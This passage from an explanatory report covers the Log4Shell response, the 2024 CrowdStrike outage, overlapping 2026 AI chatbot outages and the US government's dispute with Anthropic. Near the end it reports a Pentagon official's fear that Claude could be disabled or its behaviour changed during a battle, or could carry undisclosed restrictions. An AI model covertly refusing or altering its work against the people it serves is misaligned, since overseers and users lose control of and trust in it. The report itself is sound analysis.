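Each organisation therefore had to search its own computers and question its suppliers. Common scanning methods often missed Log4j because it sat inside other components. On 13 December, with attacks already under way, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a useful public list of affected products, which outside researchers helped to fill in. Four days later CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.

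Engineers who could not upgrade at once could delete the file that performed the JNDI lookup, stop the program from contacting outside computers, filter out suspicious requests or disconnect the machine. These measures gave them time but did not fix the underlying problem, and later guidance replaced some of them. Upgrading was also risky, because a new version might disrupt a working system.

One federal cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, which is about 18 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. That figure covers only the response, not any damage from attacks. Organisations also put off other important work, including fixing other flaws, and the Board worried that exhausted security staff would leave the profession.

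The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had people ready to act. Israel's national cyber agency, for example, combined scans for the flaw with an existing database of equipment and settings. Its officials attributed their quick response to having the right people and resources in place.

### The software bill of materials

A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a piece of software. If the appointments company had provided one, the hospital could have searched it for Log4j instead of waiting for the company to investigate.

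An executive order from May 2021, seven months before Log4Shell, had already set out a plan for the federal government's suppliers to provide SBOMs. But when the Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, none reported using one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j.

Suppliers described the same component in different ways in their SBOMs, and some did not give its version. An entry that said only "Log4j" did not show whether a product had the flaw, which is present in version 2.14 but not in version 2.17.1. The inconsistencies also made SBOMs hard for customers to search automatically. The Board still recommended that software developers supply SBOMs and improve them as the tools got better.

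An accurate SBOM can still go out of date. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) warns that SBOMs increasingly list what scanning tools can see instead of what the software actually runs. If a programmer downloads a component outside the company's approved system, it may not appear on the list. Sonatype, which maintains Maven Central, sells tools for managing components, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But the point is hard to dispute, and it would apply equally to an inventory of the AI models an organisation uses.

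With a perfect SBOM, the hospital could find out in minutes that its appointments system contained Log4j. It would still need someone to repair the system or a safe way to manage without it.

### Fewer serious attacks than expected

By July 2022, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it had expected to find that Log4Shell had done serious damage. Exploitation had also been lower than many experts predicted, which somewhat surprised the Board.

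Some attacks succeeded. Between January and March 2022, one security company investigated several cases in which criminals had used the flaw to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Other attackers installed software that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The security company Check Point saw hackers working for a government use the flaw. Another wave of attacks began on 19 January against servers running VMware Horizon, a product that lets employees work remotely.

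The Board was cautious about its finding because nobody had a reliable count of the break-ins. Many organisations did not record whether an attacker had used Log4j, and victims mostly did not have to report attacks. Security researchers and criminals were both scanning the internet for vulnerable computers, and defenders often could not tell them apart. The company Akamai estimated that about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources. A large number of attempts was therefore weak evidence that there were many attackers, and even weaker evidence of successful break-ins.

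The Board also had only 90 days for its review. It consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals but did not reach every industry, and it named medical devices and home networking equipment as possible gaps. Some break-ins may also still have been undetected when the Board published its review, only seven months after Log4Shell became public. In an earlier attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders had access to its systems for about 14 months. However, US intelligence agencies told the Board that their own analysis did not contradict its account.

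The way Log4Shell worked may explain some of the gap between the fears and the known damage. The Y2K fault could cause failures on its own when the date changed, whereas a vulnerable copy of Log4j worked normally until an attacker reached it and got it to log text crafted to exploit the flaw. Thousands of organisations therefore shared the vulnerability but did not all fail at once. Some had time to repair their systems before an attacker got in, and others had copies that outsiders could not easily reach. As with Y2K, it is hard to tell how much of the mild outcome was due to the repairs.

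This protection depends on how attackers behave. They could break into many organisations quietly and then damage them all on the same day, which would turn the shared weakness into a common-mode failure. There is no sign in the Board's review that anyone did this with Log4j.

Attackers also tried to exploit a more recent flaw, Java4Shell. When Kovacs (2026) reported the attempts on 19 November in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

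### Vulnerable copies five years later

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. The evidence so far supports this. According to Sonatype, programmers and their automated systems downloaded more than 42 million vulnerable copies of Log4j in 2025, or 13% of all Log4j downloads. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that the share ranged from 8% to 29% in the ten countries with the most software developers.

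Woollacott (2026), in *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*, reported in December 2026 that people were still downloading vulnerable versions millions of times a month. The newest figure, one in ten, is slightly lower than the earlier 13%, but it covers only log4j-core, the part of Log4j that contained the flaw, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many computers are at risk. Companies often build their software with automated systems that may download the same components again for every build, so one neglected project can account for thousands of downloads. An old server that nobody has updated since 2020 may still run a vulnerable copy without adding to the count.

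Surveys of actual applications give a better idea, though they are older and do not all measure the same thing. IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites data from the security company Contrast Security, which found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications in late 2024. In 2023, Veracode, another security company, found Log4Shell itself in only 2.8% of the applications it scanned that used Log4j. A further 32% used the original Log4j 1, which its developers retired in 2015 and which has other unpatched flaws. Some of the difference between 12% and 2.8% may therefore come from what each company counted as vulnerable.

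Attackers have kept trying to exploit Log4Shell. Singh and colleagues monitored 209 internet addresses in India that hosted no services, so nobody had an ordinary reason to contact them. Between December 2021 and October 2025, these addresses received 704,407 Log4Shell exploit attempts. About 93% of the attempts contained instructions to run commands or download more software, so most went beyond checking for the flaw.

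The number of attempts peaked in 2023, and 2025 was the second-busiest year. Singh and colleagues traced about 95% of the 2023 traffic to six addresses in Poland and almost 99% of the 2025 traffic to 24 addresses in Germany. The high counts in those years therefore do not mean that more people were attacking. The study could not measure successful break-ins because the monitored addresses had nothing to break into.

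Sonatype blames ordinary habits for the continued downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions, even though the corrected version is free. A team chooses a version once and copies it into new projects for years. When Log4j arrives through another component, no team may feel responsible for it. Security scanners produce long lists of warnings without making clear which upgrade to install first, and managers reward new features more readily than maintenance. AI coding assistants can add to the problem by recommending versions that were common in the older code they were trained on.

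These habits affect much more than Log4j. Sonatype counted nearly 1.8 billion avoidable downloads in 2025 of vulnerable versions of four other Java components that had fixed versions available, more than 40 times the figure for Log4j. Old copies of open-weight AI models can also remain in use after a fixed version is released.

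## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and some emergency call centres went down. There was no attacker. Many organisations had at least a few days to find the Log4Shell flaw in their systems before anyone exploited it, but CrowdStrike's customers learned of the fault when their computers stopped working.

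### What the Falcon sensor does

CrowdStrike's main product is Falcon, and the *sensor* is the part that customers install on each computer. The sensor does the job of antivirus software and also watches how programs behave. If a word processor began to encrypt every file on the disk, for example, the sensor could stop it and alert the customer's security staff.

On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, the disks and every other program. Most programs run outside the kernel, where Windows keeps them apart from one another, so it can close a crashed web browser and keep running. But if kernel code tries to read memory that isn't there, Windows stops the whole computer and shows a blue screen, because continuing could damage the user's data.

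CrowdStrike accepts this risk because running in the kernel lets the sensor see programs start and files change, and block harmful ones immediately, as the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains. The sensor also loads early in startup, so that malware cannot get in first.

Apple restricts access to the kernel on its Macs. Microsoft blamed a 2009 agreement with the European Union for its failure to do the same, and the Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability & Cybersecurity* (2024) treats the outage as a consequence of such rules. But the agreement required only that Microsoft give rival security companies the same access as its own security products. Pixel Envy's *CrowdStrike Fallout* argues that Microsoft could have closed the kernel to everyone if it had also given up kernel access for its own products.

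CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. A new version contains new code, which goes through long internal tests and Microsoft's certification programme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends *Rapid Response Content*, data that tells the existing code what to look for. If criminals start using a new technique, CrowdStrike can describe it in a small file and send that to every customer.

Customers could postpone a new version of the sensor but could not control when new content arrived. The certification did not cover later content either, because the tests used the files that were current at the time. Content files contain no code, but a program can still crash on data it is not prepared for, as some did on the two digits 00 in January 2000.

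### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse *named pipes*, channels through which programs on one computer pass data to each other. The template has fields that CrowdStrike's engineers fill in with patterns that suggest an attack. When a program creates a pipe, the sensor gathers information about it and compares each piece with the matching field.

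The form had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every form CrowdStrike sent out had a *wildcard* in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing 21st value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more completed forms in a file called Channel File 291. One had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st value and compare it with the pattern.

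The sensor kept a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value. To find the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and treated the next number in memory as an address. The code checked that this number wasn't zero, which programmers use to mean "no address". The number passed that check but didn't point to valid memory, so when the sensor tried to read from that address, Windows stopped the computer.

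This is an *out-of-bounds read*, one of the most familiar programming mistakes. Programmers usually prevent it by checking the length of a list before reading from it. CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July.

### The checks that missed it

CrowdStrike had several opportunities to catch the mismatch between 21 and 20. The table lists them in order, with the corrections the company described in August 2024.

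| Stage | Why it missed the fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values supplied | The tools now compare them |
| Automated tests of the template | The test forms all had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now put a specific pattern in each field |
| Stress test | The test form matched any possible value | Every new form now gets its own test |
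| Content Validator, which checks files before release | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values | It now rejects patterns for values the sensor does not supply |
| The sensor on the customer's computer | It did not check whether the list had a 21st entry | It now checks |
| Release to customers | The file had no staged rollout | New content now goes out in stages |

Several of the six stages had the same weakness. The automated tests and the stress test both used wildcards, so neither read the missing value, and another wildcard test would have added little protection. The Content Validator relied on the same document that wrongly specified 21 values.

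The successful releases between February and July were misleading in the same way. Each seemed to show that the template was safe, but none used the 21st field.

CrowdStrike seems not to have loaded the finished file onto an ordinary Windows computer before sending it to customers. It had tested the template with an earlier form and relied on the Content Validator for later ones. A single test machine running the new file would probably have crashed within minutes.

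An article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, discusses whether the outage was a *normal accident*. The sociologist Charles Perrow used this term for failures that nobody can entirely prevent in a complex system, because its parts sometimes interact in unforeseen ways. Perrow also thought that most serious accidents have more ordinary causes, such as poor management, too few resources and pressure to produce. The article doesn't settle the question, but the missed checks look much more like the result of such ordinary causes. None of the corrections required a new technique, and CrowdStrike made most of them within a month.

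### Crashing at every start

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that had not yet crashed could download the replacement and keep running. But a computer that had crashed still had the bad file on its disk and could get stuck in a *boot loop*. Each time it restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the file and crashed the computer again, often before it could connect to the internet and get the replacement.

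Some computers recovered after several restarts because they downloaded the new file before crashing again. On many others, somebody had to start Windows in a limited mode that did not load the sensor, then delete the faulty file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type a 48-digit recovery key. If an organisation kept its keys on a Windows server, that server might have crashed too.

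The USENIX article mentions a widely shared but possibly untrue post about an engineer who had to recover 2,000 servers alone. At ten minutes each, that would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but its customers took days to recover. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. That figure includes any computers that never crashed, so more than 1% of those that did crash may still have been out of action.

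A *rollback*, a return to the previous version after a bad change, works only if the affected machine can still receive or find that version. The USENIX article describes *crash rejection*, a remedy that the internet company Akamai adopted about 20 years earlier, after a similar problem. With this method, a program that crashes after loading a new file does not load that file the next time it starts, so the computer can recover without help from its owner or the supplier.

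The article also compares the outage with one at the monitoring company Datadog in March 2023. An automatic update reached Datadog's machines around the world within a short time and took many of them down, and engineers again had to restore them. Those machines ran Linux, so this kind of failure is not limited to Windows or CrowdStrike. Datadog had left automatic updates on by mistake, while CrowdStrike deliberately sent content to everyone at once.

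### Flights, costs and a slow recovery at Delta

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was so large because organisations used most of these computers for their daily work. A single crashed check-in system, for example, can hold up everyone on a flight.

The outage disrupted Delta more than any other American airline. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025).

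Delta and CrowdStrike disagree about why Delta took so long to recover. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline relied on CrowdStrike and Microsoft far more than its competitors did, which CrowdStrike disputes. The companies also disagree about whether CrowdStrike tried to help. Fortune's *Delta, CrowdStrike clash over $500 million IT outage blame* (2024) reports that Bastian complained of getting only free advice, while CrowdStrike said its chief executive had contacted Bastian and received no reply.

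The faulty file crashed Delta's computers directly, but Delta said at the time that its crew-tracking system then could not keep up with the number of changes. Cancelled flights leave pilots and cabin crew in the wrong cities. If the airline cannot work out where they are, it has to cancel more flights, even after its computers are running again. CrowdStrike caused the original failure, but the design of Delta's own systems may have determined how long the disruption lasted.

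Nobody has a full count of the cost, and the published estimates cover different things:

- Delta puts its own loss at more than $500 million, or roughly $71,000 for each cancelled flight.
- The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, leaving out Microsoft. This is probably the origin of the $5 billion that many articles give for the whole outage.
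- Digital Health Insights gives a range of $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500 and close to $2 billion for healthcare.

The Parametrix figure leaves out small businesses, public services and most companies outside the United States. But an estimate of lost business can be too high if customers came back later. A shop that could not take card payments on Friday may have made some of the same sales on Saturday.

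### What happened in hospitals

On the day of the outage, John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's security adviser, said that some hospitals had noticed little or nothing while others had to delay or cancel procedures or divert patients (Healthcare Brew, *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper records (Healthcare Brew, *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*).

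Researchers at the University of California San Diego tried to measure the disruption nationally in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They used regular internet scans that check which hospital systems reply, rather than asking the hospitals. The scans covered ordinary internet addresses belonging to hospitals and the connections that let outside programs request patient records in a standard format.

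The study included 2,232 hospitals that used Epic, a common patient-record system, and had at least one of these record connections open to the public. On 19 July, 759 of them, or 34%, had at least one service that stopped responding. Of those, 460 showed up only in the scans of ordinary addresses, 206 only in the checks of record connections, and 93 in both.

Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) breaks down the 1,098 services that failed. Patients or the staff treating them used 239 of them, including systems for viewing scans and booking appointments. Another 169 helped run the hospitals, such as email and staff rotas, and 58 were for research. The researchers could not classify the rest or thought they did not matter to the hospitals' work. Many services came back within six hours, but 43 were down for more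 than 48 hours.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". It objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, had CrowdStrike installed, or were actually down when they did not reply. The researchers had acknowledged the last point, writing that a missing reply strongly suggests downtime but can have other causes.

The objection is fair but incomplete. Some of the 759 hospitals may have had an unrelated fault that day, and others may have lost a service because a supplier's computers crashed. But the scans could also miss a lot of disruption. They had trouble detecting systems behind a firewall or in the cloud, and they normally could not detect a computer on a ward, so a hospital could have had hundreds of crashed computers and still have responded to every scan. The figure of 759 is therefore a rough sign that disruption was widespread,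 not a count of the hospitals that CrowdStrike's file affected.

The study also did not measure harm to patients. The USENIX article says some people probably died or suffered lasting harm because hospitals and emergency services had less capacity, but this is a plausible judgement rather than a finding.

### Who was spared

CrowdStrike sent the faulty file only to Windows machines, so Macs and Linux computers were unaffected. The file affected only Windows machines that had sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during the 78 minutes it was available. A laptop that was switched off during that time would have downloaded the corrected file when it was next turned on.

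The time of day therefore mattered. At 04:09 UTC it was just after midnight in New York, early morning in London and early afternoon in Sydney. Many American office workers had turned their computers off, but hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres work through the night, so their computers were more likely to be on.

The July update did not affect Linux users, but *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and the Digital Monoculture* (2024), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that a CrowdStrike update in April had disrupted computers running two versions of Linux. Few organisations ran CrowdStrike's software on those versions, so hardly anyone else noticed. In both cases a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled the machines that received it, and the scale of the disruption depended on how many people used the same combination of products.

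Some organisations had the faulty file but coped without their computers. The airline Ryanair, for example, boarded passengers using paper lists. The USENIX article recommends practising this under realistic conditions, because a drill can reveal that the printed list is out of date or that nobody remembers the procedure. Drills take staff time and printouts need regular updates, so organisations have to pay for this preparation even in years when nothing goes wrong.

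### Why so many organisations had the same product

People usually blame CrowdStrike's popularity on regulation, market concentration or the pursuit of profit. These explain different parts of what happened, although they are often presented as competing explanations.

Regulation helps to explain why so many organisations had this kind of product. According to the USENIX article, companies have to satisfy many security standards, and buying a ready-made product is the easiest way to show an auditor that they comply. Dividing a network into separate zones or limiting what each employee can access may protect it just as well, but is harder to demonstrate. The article argues that this has created a captive market for CrowdStrike and a few competitors. However, the standards generally don't specify which supplier a company must use, so they could explain why a hospital and an airline both have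 security software in the kernel, but not why both chose CrowdStrike.

EFF blames weak competition. It says three companies control half of the market for this kind of software, with Microsoft and CrowdStrike the largest. It wants regulators to enforce antitrust law more strictly and make it easier for customers to switch suppliers.

CrowdStrike had only a modest share of the market, but its update disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. More competition would reduce the number of customers each fault reaches but would not prevent the faults. If a region's hospitals all use one product that fails once in ten years, each hospital can expect one failure in that time. That would still be true if they switched to ten equally reliable products, each used by a tenth of the hospitals. The region would have about one failure a year instead of one every ten years, but during each failure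 the other nine-tenths of its hospitals could normally take patients from those affected.

The USENIX article favours this kind of variety across a region, because running two sets of tools may be too expensive for a single hospital. A regulator or health authority would probably have to arrange it, since a hospital choosing its own software has little reason to ask what its neighbours use.

Variety can also help attackers. ProMarket cites the computer scientists Fred Schneider and Kenneth Birman, who observe that diversity "multiplies the number of distinct attacks that can compromise some platform". If a company runs five security products, a criminal who needs only one way in has five to try. This is a serious objection when the danger is a break-in, particularly if an intruder can move from one computer to the rest. It matters much less for an accidental crash, where the main concern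 is how many computers stop at the same time.

Customers also benefit from sharing a supplier. When CrowdStrike sees a new attack on one customer, it can protect the others. CrowdStrike (2026) tells investors that this creates a "powerful network effect", in which more data makes the product better for everyone. The mechanism is real, though the company has an interest in promoting it. Smaller suppliers would each know about fewer attacks unless they shared what they learned.

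In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that neither CrowdStrike nor its customers had prepared for such a failure because backups and slow, careful releases cost money every year and bring in nothing until something breaks. A supplier also earns more by making itself hard to remove from its customers' systems. When it fails, it pays only a fraction of the total cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the failure.

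Cost explains the missing precautions better than either of the other accounts. No standard required CrowdStrike to send the file to everyone at once, and a company with a smaller market share could have made the same choice. But it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to cost alone, because CrowdStrike also competed on speed and its customers wanted protection from new attacks as soon as possible.

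### Sending updates in stages

In a *staged rollout*, a company sends an update to a few machines first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Schneier and Raghavan suggest releasing to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% on 19 July and stopped there, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new content in stages, first to a small test group and then to a series of larger ones, which the company calls rings. After each stage, the company waits and collects data from the computers that have the new content. If they crash, slow down or raise too many false alarms, the company can return them to the previous version.

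The drawback is that customers in the later rings remain exposed to a new attack for longer. How much longer depends on the fault the company is looking for. The USENIX article estimates that a severe problem usually shows up within minutes, but a subtle one may take several hours or more to detect. Schneier and Raghavan say a staged rollout can take months for complex and critical software, but that seems excessive for a small file of attack patterns. Waiting even 15 minutes after the first ring would probably have revealed this fault, because crashed computers stop reporting to CrowdStrike. A change that made an AI model slightly worse would not give such an obvious signal.

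CrowdStrike also gave customers control over when and where they receive new content. An airline can now install an update on its office laptops first and on its check-in desks only after the laptops have run it safely. This protects the desks even if CrowdStrike's own staged rollout misses a problem. But customers who wait rely on others to go first. If most of them delayed by a day and nobody used the content in the meantime, they would all receive an untested update.

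In June 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of a way for security companies to build products that run outside the kernel, where a crash would be much less likely to stop Windows. It also began to require security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. Another change, quick machine recovery, lets a Windows computer that keeps failing to start connect to the internet from a separate recovery mode and download a repair. In 2024, people had to visit many of the crashed machines because those machines could not stay running long enough to download a fix.

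Moving security software out of the kernel is likely to take longer than the other changes. In its 2024 analysis, CrowdStrike wrote that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could work without any kernel driver. Until then, suppliers need ordinary precautions, such as checking the length of a list.

### Who paid

CrowdStrike has paid for only a small part of the damage. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, records $60 million in legal and other costs from the incident in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the following year, after allowing for insurance. With another $18 million in the three months to April 2026, the total is about $196 million, less than 4% of the $5.4 billion in damage that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500. These figures leave out the deals that CrowdStrike offered customers to make up for the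 outage, so the company's full cost was higher.

Customers did not leave the company in large numbers either. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the yearly value of its subscriptions was $5.84 billion at the end of July 2026, up 25% from a year earlier. This fits Schneier and Raghavan's view that markets do little to punish such failures. It could also mean that customers thought the product was worth the risk or found it too hard to replace.

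Most of the lawsuits against CrowdStrike have failed. A court dismissed the investors' case in January 2026, and the investors did not appeal. Airline passengers lost their case in June 2025 and lost again on appeal in May 2026. Recovering losses through insurance has not been simple for customers. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that one of United's insurers refuses to pay, saying that others have already compensated the airline in full.

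Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and the case is ongoing. The airline accused CrowdStrike of cutting corners and failing to test the update, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. CrowdStrike's own analysis partly supports the accusation. The company had tested the template and checked the file with its Content Validator, but it had not tried the finished file in a working sensor.

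In May 2025, the judge dismissed some of Delta's claims and allowed others to proceed. News outlets summed up the ruling in opposite ways. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasised that Delta could try to prove gross negligence (extreme carelessness), while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* focused on the dismissed fraud claims.

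CrowdStrike's lawyer expects its contract with Delta to limit any payment to less than $10 million, about 2% of what Delta says it lost. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence, one of the surviving claims, so Delta could recover far more if it proves that claim. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the case in mid-2026. The US government has closed its investigation into Delta's slow recovery and treatment of passengers, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

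## When AI services become unavailable to many users at once

CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own computers, but when a hosted AI model goes down, its customers can only wait or use something else. On 3 September 2026, the AI services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. People can also lose access to a model that still works. In February 2026, the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute over what the military could do with it.

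### Three outages in one morning

Anthropic's Claude began to return errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time (9:23 in New York and early afternoon in London). Grok, made by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), went down seven minutes later, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed at 7:43. Walker (2026) wrote that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

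| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors later that morning | A routing error |

Routing directs each request to a computer that can answer it. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI corrected the routing error after about 34 minutes but then recorded another period of errors. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the end of that second period at 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) puts it at 9:55.

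The length of the overlap depends on whether those later errors count. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) puts it at 93 minutes, from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery, which treats ChatGPT as down throughout. If only the routing error counts, all three were down together for 34 minutes.

Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth affected service because its users had complained of failed and slow answers. Google did not confirm an outage, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google's service history showed no Gemini incident that day.

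### The computing centre in Memphis

Many people assumed the three services shared a supplier. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, repeated a report that blamed Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and said all three companies relied on it heavily. But Azure's public status page showed no broad incident, and neither Amazon nor Google reported downtime in its cloud service. People also suspected Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, but the company told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

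The Azure theory has lasted anyway. *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, still lists Azure as a possible cause and dates the outage to June 2024.

The evidence of a link between Grok and Claude is better. SpaceXAI said that the failure in Memphis had stopped Grok, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. It did not name them or explain what had failed. Anthropic is one of its tenants. ITPro reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

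Claude's errors and Grok's outage began within minutes of each other, and a company might describe the loss of a rented data centre as an "infrastructure issue". Claude returned more errors than usual but did not stop completely, which would be expected if Anthropic had lost some of its computers and kept the rest, since it also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But many other faults would look the same from outside, and Anthropic has not said whether the Memphis data centre was involved.

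The link is harder to explain if Anthropic had the whole of Colossus 1, because Grok was then presumably running somewhere else. Constantin reports that SpaceX rented out the centre after having trouble connecting it to its other data centres. With Grok elsewhere, a single failure would have had to affect two sets of computers, perhaps through a shared power supply or network connection. That is possible on neighbouring sites, but SpaceXAI has not said which part of its Memphis operation went down.

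ChatGPT's outage is harder still to connect to Memphis. It began 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI gave a different explanation, a routing error. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would be a cascade, with the first two outages causing the third, but there is no public evidence that a surge in traffic caused the routing error.

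The overlap could also have been a coincidence. If each service had one three-hour outage a week, at a random time, all three would be down together about once in 20 years. If Claude and Grok failed from a shared cause, the overlap would be much less of a coincidence, because any given three-hour outage would overlap with one at ChatGPT about one time in 28. The weekly rate is invented for the example. Real outages probably cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, which would make overlaps more likely than the calculation suggests.

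None of the companies seems to have published a detailed account since. A shared failure in Memphis is therefore a reasonable guess for Claude and Grok, but a common cause for all three is still speculation.

Even without a confirmed cause, the rental agreement shows that competing models can depend on the same buildings. A company might pay for Claude and keep Grok as a backup without knowing that Anthropic rents computers from Grok's owner, since neither contract would necessarily mention it. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when providers fail together and do not explain why, customers cannot judge how concentrated their risks are.

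### What users lost

No one has documented effects on organisations like those of the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024. Reports on the 3 September outages mention no cancelled flights, postponed operations or failed emergency lines. People could not use the chatbots, and programmers could not use Claude Code and Codex, tools that write and edit software. The outages also affected the connections that let other companies' products use Claude and Grok, so some of those products must have failed too. Dai listed lost revenue, delayed decisions and unhappy customers as possible results, but gave no example or figure from that day.

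CrowdStrike's file went out just after midnight in New York, whereas the AI services failed at the start of the American working day and during the European afternoon, so their timing was not especially lucky. The difference had more to do with how people used the products and how service was restored. An airline could not check passengers in on a crashed computer, but most office workers could write their own emails for a morning. Once the AI companies had repaired their systems, the services came back for everybody without anyone having to visit a machine.

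Some disruption may have gone unreported. A company whose programmers lost half a day has little reason to announce it, and nobody seems to have attempted a study like the one that scanned hospital systems after the CrowdStrike outage. But a grounded airline or a closed emergency department would have been hard to hide, so harm on that scale probably did not occur.

The outages caused problems for organisations that planned to switch to another provider in an emergency. A customer who switched from Claude to Grok would have found Grok failing too, and one who then tried ChatGPT would have had a little over an hour before it also failed.

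### Why the US government stopped using Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military contractors had also built Claude into their own products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

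In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop these too. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label usually meant for foreign adversaries who might sabotage equipment. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

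Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies that already depended on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

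Anthropic's stated objections were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the restrictions "reasonable" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

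The government's main argument was that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He said that the company had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the government also feared that Claude might contain undisclosed restrictions that could endanger soldiers and civilians.

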